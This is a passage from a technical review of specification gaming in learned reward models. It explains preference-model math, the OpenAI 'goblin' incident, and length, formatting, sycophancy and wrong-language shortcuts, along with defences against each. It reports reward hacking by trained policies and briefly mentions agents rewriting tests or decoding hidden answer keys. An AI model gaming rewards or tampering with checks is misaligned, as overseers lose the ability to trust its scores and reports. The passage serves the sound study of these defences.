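# Combined defences against specification gaming in learned reward models

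## What is a learned reward model, and how can it be gamed?

A learned reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the outputs of another AI system during that system's training. Developers use one when no simple program can check the work, such as when the task is to write a clear explanation. They collect judgements about which outputs people prefer, fit a model to predict those judgements, and train the system to produce outputs that the model scores highly. The system can then learn to raise its score without doing the task any better, which researchers call specification gaming or reward hacking.

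OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a small case in unusual detail. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI noticed only because a safety researcher had come across a few examples and asked colleagues to include the words in a check on verbal tics, and the increase did not look alarming. Use of the words grew with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that it was concentrated in the "Nerdy" personality, an option whose instructions asked for playful language. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its uses of "goblin".

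OpenAI then compared outputs from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs on the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score outputs with these words higher. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes this reward as a reward model built for the Nerdy persona.

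The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, yet the use of creature words rose by nearly the same relative proportion without it. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop. The reward favoured playful outputs, some of which mentioned goblins, and developers reused model outputs as training examples, which made the next model more likely to mention goblins. This account is plausible because the two rates rose together and GPT-5.5's training data contained many mentions of creatures, but this evidence doesn't come from a controlled test. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so OpenAI gave the model in Codex, its coding tool, a written instruction never to mention goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant (reproduced in Willison, 2026).

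OpenAI rewarded mentions of goblins by accident. The company's post does not describe how it built the Nerdy reward, but the standard method for building one is public and can easily produce such accidents.

### From comparisons to a score

A reward model is usually trained on comparisons. An annotator sees a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that this is often easier than writing an expert response. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) used the method on short film clips of an agent's behaviour. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, used it on text. Its reward model was a language model with the final layer that predicts the next word removed, trained to output a single number for a prompt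 and a response.

The link between the number and the annotator's choice is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ for the responses, and $r$ for the score. The probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores predict a coin toss, a lead of one point predicts that the annotator picks the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, and a lead of three points, 95%.

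Training makes the annotators' choices as probable as possible under the model by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all pairs, where $y_w$ is the winner and $y_l$ the loser. Each pair raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's. The adjustment is large when the model had the order wrong and small when it already had the order right by a wide margin. The loss has no term for accuracy or clarity, so the model can reduce it by using any feature of the text that helps to predict the winner.

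Some developers skip this training and prompt a language model, called an LLM judge, to grade responses, then use the grade as the reward. A rubric judge also receives a list of criteria to apply. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) notes that a reward from an AI judge inherits that judge's blind spots. A rubric helps only up to a point because, as Wahi (2026) observes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, the verdict still depends on how the judge interprets the criteria.

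### From a score to a policy

Researchers call the model in training the policy, written $\pi$: a rule that gives every possible response to a prompt some probability. Training starts from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally one that can already follow instructions, and looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

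The first term is the average score of the policy's responses, and the second is the KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and is zero when the two are identical; $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalised. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes much of the craft as deciding how to spend a "KL budget". According to Rafailov and colleagues, a limit is needed because a policy that moves too far from the reference model produces text that the reward model no longer scores accurately, or collapses onto a few high-scoring answers.

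This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy's probability for each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$ and divided by $Z(x)$, which makes the probabilities sum to one. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and one scores a point higher, the best policy produces the higher-scoring one 2.7 times as often as the other at $\beta = 1$, and about 22,000 times as often at $\beta = 0.1$. Only the difference in reward affects this ratio, so an extra point for mentioning a goblin has the same effect as an extra point for a better argument.

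The size of the scores matters as well as their order. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by that constant. Two reward models that rank every pair of responses identically can therefore produce different policies.

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, because it sums over every possible response, so training approximates the solution. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), samples a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Responses that score above the mean become more likely, and those that score below it become less likely. Because of the division, if three responses score 1.0 and a fourth scores 1.1, the fourth is reinforced as strongly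 as if it had scored 2.0. A trivial quirk of the reward model can therefore steer the update when nothing else separates the responses.

Best-of-N samples N responses and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, without changing the model's weights. This moves the output distribution by a KL divergence of at most $\log N - (N-1)/N$, or about 1.8 for N = 16. A larger N also creates more chances for a response to be selected because of a scoring error.

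### What counts as gaming

The proxy reward is the score that training maximises, and the true reward is the quality the designers want. Nobody observes the true reward directly, so researchers approximate it with expert review, separate tests or a stronger model.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual definition of the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one example, designers wanted a simulated robot to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside, but the robot flipped the red block over instead. Learning the reward from people does not remove the problem. Another agent was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, which made the human evaluator think it had succeeded.

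A policy games a learned reward model through shortcuts, which are features of a response that earn reward without making the response better. A shortcut becomes an exploit once the policy has learned to use it. Creature words were a shortcut in the Nerdy reward and had become an exploit by the time they appeared across ChatGPT. Within the Nerdy persona itself, an occasional goblin was arguably what the user had asked for. Wahi describes a clearer case from a production system in which an LLM judge checked the reasons given for reported defects. A revised prompt that copied the judge's preferred vocabulary raised the judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

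Some researchers use "reward hacking" only for cases where the true reward falls. That definition would exclude Wahi's example, where the true reward failed to rise. A wider definition that includes such cases is more useful for deciding whether a higher score means a better model.

Gaming a reward model is different from tampering, which means altering the checker itself. A coding agent tampers when it rewrites its unit tests so that they always pass, whereas a policy that games a reward model only writes text, which the reward model scores as it would any other. Rogero collects many cases of cheating on tests from 2026, including agents that extracted hidden test suites or decoded stored answer keys. Developers can respond to those by securing the files, but this doesn't help when a reward model gives a response the wrong score. This report is about learned reward models and discusses tampering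 only for comparison.

### Why comparisons cannot settle what deserves reward

Collecting more comparisons is only a partial fix for a faulty reward model, because many different reward functions can fit the same comparisons.

Part of this ambiguity is harmless. Adding an amount that depends only on the prompt to every score doesn't change the Bradley–Terry difference, and Rafailov and colleagues show that it doesn't change the optimal policy either. Several reward functions will often fit the data equally well, even with infinite data. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives the general test for whether this matters: whether those functions lead to different results in use.

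Suppose that completeness and length always increased together in the responses annotators compared. A reward function based on completeness would then predict the same choices as one based on length, and so would any blend of the two. Even a million more pairs of the same kind would not distinguish them. But the policy can write responses unlike any in the data, such as long, empty ones, which the length function would score high and the completeness function would score low.

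Real data are less tidy, and varied enough comparisons can distinguish two features. Still, Lamparth and colleagues treat the problem as independent of sample size, because a feature unrelated to quality can look the same in preference data as one that is related to it. Such features also tend to occur together, so penalising one can push the policy towards another. Sometimes the labels themselves are at fault. Wang and colleagues note that annotators who struggle to evaluate a complex answer may take length as a sign of thoroughness. A reward model that favours length has then learned the annotators' own bias, and more labels from the same people would only reinforce it.

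*UNMASK* (2026) describes a method that searches labelled text for surface features that predict the label, and applies it to RewardBench 2, a benchmark that pairs preferred responses with rejected ones. Markdown headers predicted the label in the factuality questions, as did a didactic opening in mathematics. In a subset called Focus, nine of the ten strongest features concerned things other than wording, chiefly length and formatting. These features marked the rejected responses, so length does not always indicate the preferred one. In the subset on following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate features held up. These correlations in a benchmark show what a reward model could learn, not what any particular model has learned. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) cites earlier studies of reward models themselves, which found that they reward keywords, flattery or length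 regardless of quality.

### What happens under heavy optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of such errors. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its score as the true reward. They had it label 100,000 comparisons, trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, and optimised policies against the proxies. As optimisation continued, the proxy reward kept rising, but the true reward peaked and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the true reward followed $d(a - bd)$ under best-of-N and $d(a - b\log d)$ under reinforcement learning, where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. They chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted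 the results up to N = 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the decline. A KL penalty did not increase the true reward at a given KL divergence and acted like stopping early, though they warn that this finding may be sensitive to training settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. Wang and colleagues overstate the result when they call the eventual decline in true reward "a structural guarantee". Gao and colleagues' analysis implies that if the proxy were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, the true reward would keep rising, only more slowly than the proxy. It falls only when the errors are of another kind, such as ones concentrated among the highest-scoring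 responses. Wahi cites work on selection methods like best-of-N that finds several possible curves, including steady improvement and immediate decline.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how large a KL budget a given amount of preference data can support. In their theory, the attainable gain in true reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL budget, so 100 times as many comparisons justifies only about 4.6 more units of KL divergence. They tested how the gain depends on $M$ using a 70-billion-parameter model as the true reward, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Logarithmic forms fitted far better than growth proportional to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. The outer square root is less certain, because $\log M$ without it fitted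 about as well for the smallest proxy. They have not yet tested the law with human annotators or on a policy whose weights change in training.

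## How are formatting and length shortcuts closed one at a time?

Length and formatting are the best-studied shortcuts, largely because a program can count words, asterisks and list items. Researchers can test a reward model on two responses that differ only in formatting, and can design a fix for that specific feature. Most published fixes target one feature, or a short list that the developer has to write in advance.

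### How the preference starts and grows

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) compared the winning and losing responses in four preference datasets. In votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers, winners averaged 192 words and losers 160. The voters also favoured bold text, lists, exclamation marks and agreeable openings such as "Sure". GPT-4 had the same preferences, usually more strongly, and also favoured emojis and links, which the voters did not.

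These averages can't show that formatting caused the choice, since a response with a list may also be better organised. So the researchers took responses that contained a pattern, removed it, and asked each rater to choose between the two versions, using 200 pairs per pattern. A rater indifferent to formatting would pick the formatted version half the time. GPT-4 Turbo picked the bold version 89.5% of the time and the emoji version 87%. Reward models were less uniform. FsfairX, an open reward model based on Llama 3, picked bold 95.5% of the time but emojis only 15%. A version of FsfairX that other developers had fine-tuned on data meant to remove several biases, though not formatting, picked bold less often (77.5%) but lists more often (84%, up from 68.5%).

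A very small amount of data is enough to create such a preference. Zhang and colleagues removed every example containing the pattern under test from a set of comparisons, then added pairs in which the formatted version of a response beat the plain one. The reward model trained on the cleaned data picked the list version 51% of the time. Adding list pairs equal to 0.7% of the dataset, a few hundred examples at most, raised this to 77.5%. The same share of bold pairs raised the figure for bold from 57.5% to 88%. These pairs have a large effect because only the formatting can explain their labels, and the cleaned data contain no examples in which the formatted response loses.

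Optimisation then amplifies the preference. With a reward model biased towards both patterns, the share of best-of-N outputs containing bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as N grew, and the share containing lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. Training had a larger effect. The researchers started with a model that used bold in 0.4% of its responses and trained it with DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse responses, here chosen by the reward model. Bold rose to 4.2% when the policy wrote all the responses before training began, and to 26.9% when it wrote new ones in each of three rounds, with the same total number of queries to the reward model. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that also samples as it trains, reached 22.7%. The starting policy wrote few bold responses for the reward model to favour, but each new round sampled from a policy that used bold more often than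 the previous one.

These results don't show that the policies got worse overall. The policies learned to format under both methods, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 76.9% to 80.5% under the three-round method and fell to 73.6% under PPO.

The obvious remedy is to delete the formatted examples, but Zhang and colleagues had to delete 57% of their pairs to clear both patterns. Bold text and lists had almost no effect on the resulting reward model's scores, but the model's accuracy on a set of difficult chat comparisons fell from 71.4% to 64.4%.

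### Taking length out of the score

A length penalty leaves the reward model alone and subtracts a charge from its score:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \alpha L(y)$$

Here $L(y)$ is the length of the response and $\alpha$ is a constant that the developer chooses. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) tested a penalty of 0.001 per character, so a response 1,000 characters longer than another needs one extra point from the reward model to get the same final score.

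This crude penalty works better on some tests than its reputation suggests. On RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models, it raised FsfairX's accuracy from 77.9% to 85.1% on pairs where the better response was shorter, and lowered it only from 95.1% to 93.5% on pairs where the better response was longer. The tradeoff was worse on RM-Bench, which varies the style of responses separately from their content. Accuracy there rose by 10 points when the worse response had the more polished style, and fell by 6 points when the better response did.

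A fixed length penalty applies equally to padding and to useful detail. When Shinoda and colleagues used the penalised scores of another reward model, GRM, to label training data for Google's Gemma 2, the trained policy's responses were 22% shorter than with the unpenalised scores and 10% shorter than Gemma's responses before this training. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on the AlpacaEval benchmark, which uses another model as the judge, fell from 57.2% to 50.0%, but its length-adjusted win rate rose from 58.8% to 61.5%. The penalised policy also used more exclamation marks, 0.66 per response instead of 0.50. This may be a small case of what Lamparth and colleagues call bias substitution, but the increase did not appear with FsfairX.

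Choosing $\alpha$ is hard too, because the relation between reward and length shifts as the policy changes during training. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, moved the correction into the training of the reward model. Their model has two output layers, or heads, on top of the same network. One produces a quality score $r^Q$ and the other a length score $r^L$, and the sum of the two has to predict the annotators' choices through the usual Bradley–Terry loss. An extra loss decides which head learns what:

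$$\big|\rho(r^Q, L)\big| - \rho(r^L, L)$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch of responses. This loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score is perfectly correlated with it. A further term keeps the weights of the two heads at right angles, so that they use different features of the network. The length head accounts for the part of the annotators' choices that length can explain. Developers then discard the length head and train the policy on $r^Q$ alone.

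Chen and colleagues report in the published version that, on a test set where the longer response was preferred in 66% of pairs, the ordinary reward model's score had a correlation of 0.451 with length. The quality head's correlation was −0.03, and overall accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. When responses were of similar length, both GPT-4 and eight college students rated policies trained on the quality head above policies trained with a length penalty.

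The quality head still favoured long answers, though. On pairs where the preferred response was the shorter one, the ordinary model was right 39.3% of the time and the quality head 45.4%, which is still worse than guessing. Some of those pairs may be harder for other reasons. A score can also have no correlation with length across a whole dataset and still favour the longer of two answers to the same prompt. Requiring zero correlation is also an assumption about what people want. If complete answers tend to be longer, a head whose scores must not correlate with length has to reward completeness less.

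Zhang and colleagues adapted the two heads to formatting by replacing length with a count of bold words or list items. Every response has a length, but fewer than 2% of those in their data contained bold text, so many training batches had none and the correlation became unstable. Accuracy on ordinary chat comparisons dropped from 98.3% to 84.2%. Grouping the examples that contained the pattern, and skipping the extra loss in batches without any, restored accuracy to 98.0%. The model then picked the bold version only 54.5% of the time, down from 89%. Treating both patterns at once brought the figures to 50.5% for bold and 53% for lists, with little or no loss of accuracy. When the feature is easy to count and the batches contain enough of it, two heads are clearly better than deleting data.

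### Changing the training examples

Penalties and extra heads only work on shortcuts that someone has already identified. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this limit in *RRM* by using a property that many shortcuts share, which is that they don't depend on the prompt. They call such features, including length, bold text and emojis, context-free artefacts. The quality of an answer does depend on the prompt, but ordinary preference data do little to teach a reward model to separate quality from artefacts, because both responses in every pair are on topic. If the preferred response is longer in 80% of pairs, a model can reach 80% accuracy by counting words and ignoring the prompt.

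Their method, RRM, adds pairs that make this strategy fail. It shuffles the dataset twice, so that each prompt also receives responses written for two other prompts, and labels the new pairs by rule:

- If only one response was written for the prompt, that response wins.
- If neither was, the pair is a tie.

In the added pairs, a long response with bold text wins when it appears with its own prompt and loses when it appears with a different one. Two off-topic responses tie even if only one of them has bold text. Artefacts such as length and bold text therefore don't predict which response should win across these pairs, and nobody has had to list them.

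Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%, and a policy trained with the new reward model had a length-adjusted win rate of 52.5% on AlpacaEval, against 33.5% with the old one. Liu, Xiong and colleagues also offer a proof that the added pairs remove the causal link from artefacts to preference. The proof assumes that an artefact has the same effect whatever the prompt. But a reward model could check the topic first and favour the longer response only when both are on topic. That rule fits all the added pairs and still exploits length in the original ones. RRM therefore makes the simplest form of the shortcut harder to learn, which may be why it helps so much, but it doesn't rule out the shortcut.

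*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) groups RRM with other methods that weaken the influence of irrelevant features, and contrasts them with methods that strengthen the influence of relevant ones.

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a different observation, that a long winning response is harmless if the reward model would have preferred it anyway. Before training, simple rules produce edited copies of each winning response by stripping headings and bullets, cutting repeated sentences, and replacing confident or flattering phrases with neutral ones. A copy is used only if it keeps at least 55% of the original's tokens. The limits are stricter for mathematics and code, where a copy must also keep every number.

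During training, DynaCF scores the copies with the current reward model. Let $m$ be the winner's lead over the loser, and $m'_k$ the lead that remains after edit $k$. The sensitivity of the pair is

$$s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} |m - m'_k| + \mu \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}[m'_k < 0]$$

The first term is the average change in the lead across the $K$ edits, and the second adds a penalty, set by $\mu$, for edits that make the loser score above the winner. The pair then enters the ordinary loss with weight $\max(0.1,\, 1 - s)$. If stripping the formatting changes the lead by half a point and never reverses it, the pair counts half as much as usual. Pairs with no usable copy keep their full weight.

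On the part of RM-Bench where the worse response has the more polished style, DynaCF raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter reward model from 41.3% to 50.0%, and of an 8-billion-parameter model from 49.8% to 54.4%. Accuracy hardly changed where style and quality agree. DynaCF required about 12% more computation, and it raised the smaller model's accuracy only from below chance to chance, since random guessing between two responses scores 50%.

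When the sensitivities were computed only once, before training, accuracy on those hard pairs fell to 38.5%, lower than with no intervention. An untrained reward model has not yet learned the shortcuts, so its sensitivities lead DynaCF to down-weight the wrong pairs. Training directly on the edited copies as extra comparisons also gave worse results than using them only for measurement. Liu, Miao and colleagues tested reward models on benchmarks and did not train a policy, so it remains open whether the improvement would hold when a policy is optimised against the reward model.

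### Editing a finished reward model

Retraining a reward model for every new shortcut is costly, so researchers have looked for fixes that work on an already trained model. Shinoda and colleagues run 500 benchmark examples through the reward model and record which individual neurons' activity rises or falls with each of five features: length, number of paragraphs, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. When the model later scores a response, they set each of those neurons to its median activity over the 500 examples. The rest of the network then computes a score as if every response had the same typical amount of each feature. Most of these neurons are in the early layers, which suggests that the model detects the features before it processes much of the meaning.

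The intervention modified 1.7% of the neurons in GRM and fewer than 0.1% in FsfairX. With GRM's labels, a Llama 3 policy's AlpacaEval score rose from 37.5% to 41.9% with the length adjustment and from 47.5% to 50.1% without it. The length penalty raised the adjusted score but lowered the unadjusted one. Shinoda and colleagues present this as debiasing without a trade-off. For FsfairX, a simpler explanation is that the intervention had very little effect. FsfairX's accuracy on pairs where the better response was shorter moved from 77.9% to 78.0%, and its labels favoured the longer response as often as before.

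Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, remove a direction from the reward model's hidden state instead of removing individual neurons. The hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ is a long list of numbers that represents the whole prompt and response just before the model outputs its score. Many concepts correspond, at least roughly, to a direction in the space of hidden states, so the more of the concept a text contains, the further its hidden state lies along that direction. If verbosity is such a concept, subtracting the part of $\mathbf{h}$ along its direction should make the score insensitive to verbosity.

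To find the direction, they collect hidden states for two groups of examples that differ mainly in the feature. For length, one group contains verbose correct answers and the other contains concise correct answers to the same questions. The difference-of-means probe is the average of the first group minus the average of the second, scaled to length one:

$$\mathbf{p} = \frac{\bar{\mathbf{h}}^{+} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}^{-}}{\lVert \bar{\mathbf{h}}^{+} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}^{-} \rVert}$$

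The correction then subtracts the hidden state's component along each probe:

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{null}} = \mathbf{h} - \alpha \sum_{k=1}^{K} (\mathbf{p}_k^{\top}\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}_k$$

The strength $\alpha$ is 1 for complete removal. When there are several probes, the Gram–Schmidt procedure first makes them perpendicular so that the correction doesn't subtract their overlap twice.

It helps to see what this does to the score. Suppose the final step of the reward model is a weighted sum, $r = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h}$. Removing one probe completely gives

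$$r_{\text{null}} = r - (\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h})(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{p})$$

The correction is therefore a penalty like the one for length, but it is based on the model's internal measure of verbosity, $\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h}$, instead of a character count. Its coefficient, $\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{p}$, is the weight the reward model already gave to verbosity. The correction cancels that weight whether the model rewarded verbosity or punished it, so nobody has to choose the size or sign of the penalty.

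### What the correction achieved on five reward models

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, one from 2023 based on the DeBERTa network and four recent ones from Skywork and the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), including the leader on RewardBench 2. For the length test, they used GSM8K questions, each with a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct answer of about 171 words, and a version of the correct answer padded to about 477 words. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model scored the correct answer above the wrong one, before and after the researchers removed the length direction.

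| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 |

A model without a length bias would have the same accuracy in both columns, and removing the direction brought the columns closer together for all five models. DeBERTa had an accuracy of 83.7% that came entirely from length, so removing the direction left it guessing. It had never been able to tell right answers from wrong ones, and removing a shortcut doesn't teach a model to do so.

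The length direction was found using only maths questions, but it also worked on the varied prompts of RewardBench 2, where the correlation between DeBERTa's score and response length fell from 0.611 to 0.067.

Hedging gave the most uniform result. When the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers, the models' accuracy at ranking these above plainly stated wrong answers dropped by an average of 22.6 percentage points, ranging from 9 points for DeBERTa to 31 for the smallest Skywork model. A policy trained on such scores would learn to sound certain whether or not it was right. After the researchers removed the hedging direction, the average penalty was close to zero for every model. The corrected models still preferred the direct version of a correct answer when they had ranked the plain answers correctly, and generally came to prefer the hedged version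 when they had ranked them wrongly.

A related test shows that complete removal can do harm. The answers in this test ended with a statement of low, medium or high confidence, and the researchers measured the correlation between the confidence level each reward model preferred and whether it had picked the right answer. Complete removal of the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for the larger Skywork Qwen model. It lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13 for the Skywork Llama model, which began with the best correlation of the five, because the direction in that model carried useful information as well as bias. Removal at half strength left the Llama model's correlation unchanged.

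The third target was the position of an answer among multiple-choice options. Removal greatly reduced DeBERTa's preference for the last option, but had little effect on several of the recent models, whose preferences were weaker to begin with.

Together, these corrections reduced general accuracy only slightly. The five models averaged 70.1% on RewardBench 2 before any correction and 69.3% after the researchers removed the length, position and hedging directions together. (One caption in the paper includes the confidence directions in this combination, and another omits them.) The official test required only that the loss be smaller than 5 points, which is a generous limit, and AllenAI's model lost 1.9. For the combination, Fein and colleagues report accuracy and average rewards but not how much of each bias remained, so the results don't show whether each correction works as well in combination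 as it does alone.

Under best-of-N selection with N = 64, the length correction raised average accuracy on GSM8K from 62.1% to 62.8%, but DeBERTa accounts for the whole gain, and the other four models moved by 0.2 points or less. After the probe was refitted to longer and shorter AlpacaEval-style responses, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length among responses to the same AlpacaEval prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04.

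An earlier method by Huang and colleagues estimates the reward expected at each length and subtracts it. This cut the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all AlpacaEval prompts pooled together. Among responses to the same prompt, however, the correlation was 0.116, slightly worse than with no correction. The within-prompt correlation is the one that matters for the policy's output, because best-of-N only compares responses to the same prompt.

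### When a length fix goes too far

The four recent models in the table above all do worse when the correct answer is verbose. Their developers trained them on data curated to remove the old preference for long responses, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this has produced the opposite bias. AllenAI's model ranked the wrong answer above a verbose correct one on 44% of questions, compared with 19% when the correct answer was concise. A padded answer arguably deserves a lower score than an equally correct concise one, but it should not score below a wrong answer.

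The link to curation is an inference, because nobody trained the same model with and without the curated data. But it is consistent with the effect of Shinoda and colleagues' penalty, which made responses shorter than before training. A developer who knows only that a reward model gives longer responses higher scores can't tell how much correction is enough.

Measuring the correlation between reward and length would not have revealed the problem. On RewardBench 2, the same four models' scores still rose with length (correlations of 0.27 to 0.47). A developer who saw only those numbers might add a length penalty and make the models worse at recognising verbose correct answers. Removing the length direction raised the AllenAI model's correlation from 0.37 to 0.44, but it also improved the model's accuracy on verbose correct answers by 19 points. The two measurements differ because longer responses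 in a benchmark may also be better, whereas the GSM8K test holds correctness fixed and varies only the padding.

### Biases that a single direction does not capture

The same treatment did not work on sycophancy, narrowly defined as agreeing with the user. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model could answer correctly by itself and added a user's suggestion to the prompt. When the suggestion was wrong, the five models still gave the highest score to the response that agreed with it in 24% to 63% of cases.

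They then built a probe from responses that agreed with the user and responses that did not, and removed it. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, this cut the AllenAI model's agreement with wrong suggestions from 50% to 36%. But on questions the model would otherwise have got wrong, its acceptance of correct suggestions fell from 83% to 37%. Both measures worsened on multiple-choice GSM8K questions, where agreement with wrong suggestions rose from 76% to 89% and acceptance of correct ones fell from 96% to 28%.

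Agreeing with a user is often right, and a probe for agreement captures whatever helpful and harmful agreement have in common, so removing it damages both. To check whether the hidden states distinguish the two, the researchers trained a linear classifier to tell them apart. It scored between 0.49 and 0.77, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The equivalent classifier for length scored between 0.84 and 1.0, and removing one direction brought it close to guessing for most of the models. A better sycophancy probe would need a direction that separates harmful from helpful agreement, and these reward models do not seem to have a clear one.

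The other bias that Fein and colleagues class as resistant is a preference for the style of particular language models. For 4,800 responses, they measured how much more probable each was under one language model than under nine others, then correlated this with the reward. The correlations were weak on average, around 0.1, but all five reward models gave higher scores to text that resembled the output of Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37.

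The case against a linear fix is weaker here. The researchers argue that style is entangled with content and takes different forms for different prompts, so no single correction could remove it. But in their classifier test, removing one direction lowered the style score to between 0.53 and 0.62, much as it did for length. It is therefore unclear how much of the reward for style a probe could remove, and how much useful signal would be lost with it. The researchers advise developers to consider style when pairing a reward model with a policy, since a policy that already writes in the favoured style can get extra reward without giving better answers.

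## How can the choice of language fool a reward model?

A reward model can give a high score to a response in the wrong language, because judging what a text means and checking which language it uses are separate tasks. Translation is the clearest case, since even an accurate translation is useless if it is in the wrong language.

### Why translation scorers miss the wrong language

The usual way to score a translation is to compare it with a human one, called the reference. Many languages have few references, so developers use learned quality-estimation models, which score a translation against the source sentence alone. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when such a model supplies the reward. They used MetricX, a Google model whose scores run from −25 (worst) to 0 (best).

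MetricX receives only the source sentence and the translation, not the language the user asked for. An accurate Korean translation of an English sentence therefore looks like a good translation even if the user wanted Chinese. Repeating the English sentence preserves the meaning better than any translation could, and Liu, Ouyang and colleagues report that a repeated source gets a perfect score. In one of their English-to-Chinese examples, MetricX gave −0.66 to an English paraphrase and −3.59 to a Japanese translation, both higher than the −3.70 it gave to a Chinese version that invented details about where a doorbell was installed.

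Training data probably do little to correct this, because people who rate translations rarely see one in the wrong language. Scores are also likely to be less reliable in languages with few rated examples. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues chose MetricX partly because its underlying network was trained on text in 101 languages. But when they compared the models they trained, they relied on spBLEU, a fixed formula that counts word fragments shared with a reference translation, because they considered it more reliable for languages with little data.

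Optimisation made these errors much more common. The researchers trained LLaMAX, an open translation model with 8 billion parameters, using MetricX as the only reward. The share of its output in the wrong language rose from 7.7% to 92.4%. A much smaller model, with half a billion parameters, learned to write every translation twice, which the larger models never did. MetricX can also accept a reference as a third piece of text, so it apparently treated the second copy as a reference that matched the translation perfectly.

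### One check for each hole

WALAR, the method that Liu, Ouyang and colleagues propose, keeps MetricX and adds two checks:

$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} -25 & \text{if } y \text{ is in the wrong language} \\ r_{\text{qe}}(x,y) + 20\, r_{\text{wa}}(x,y') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

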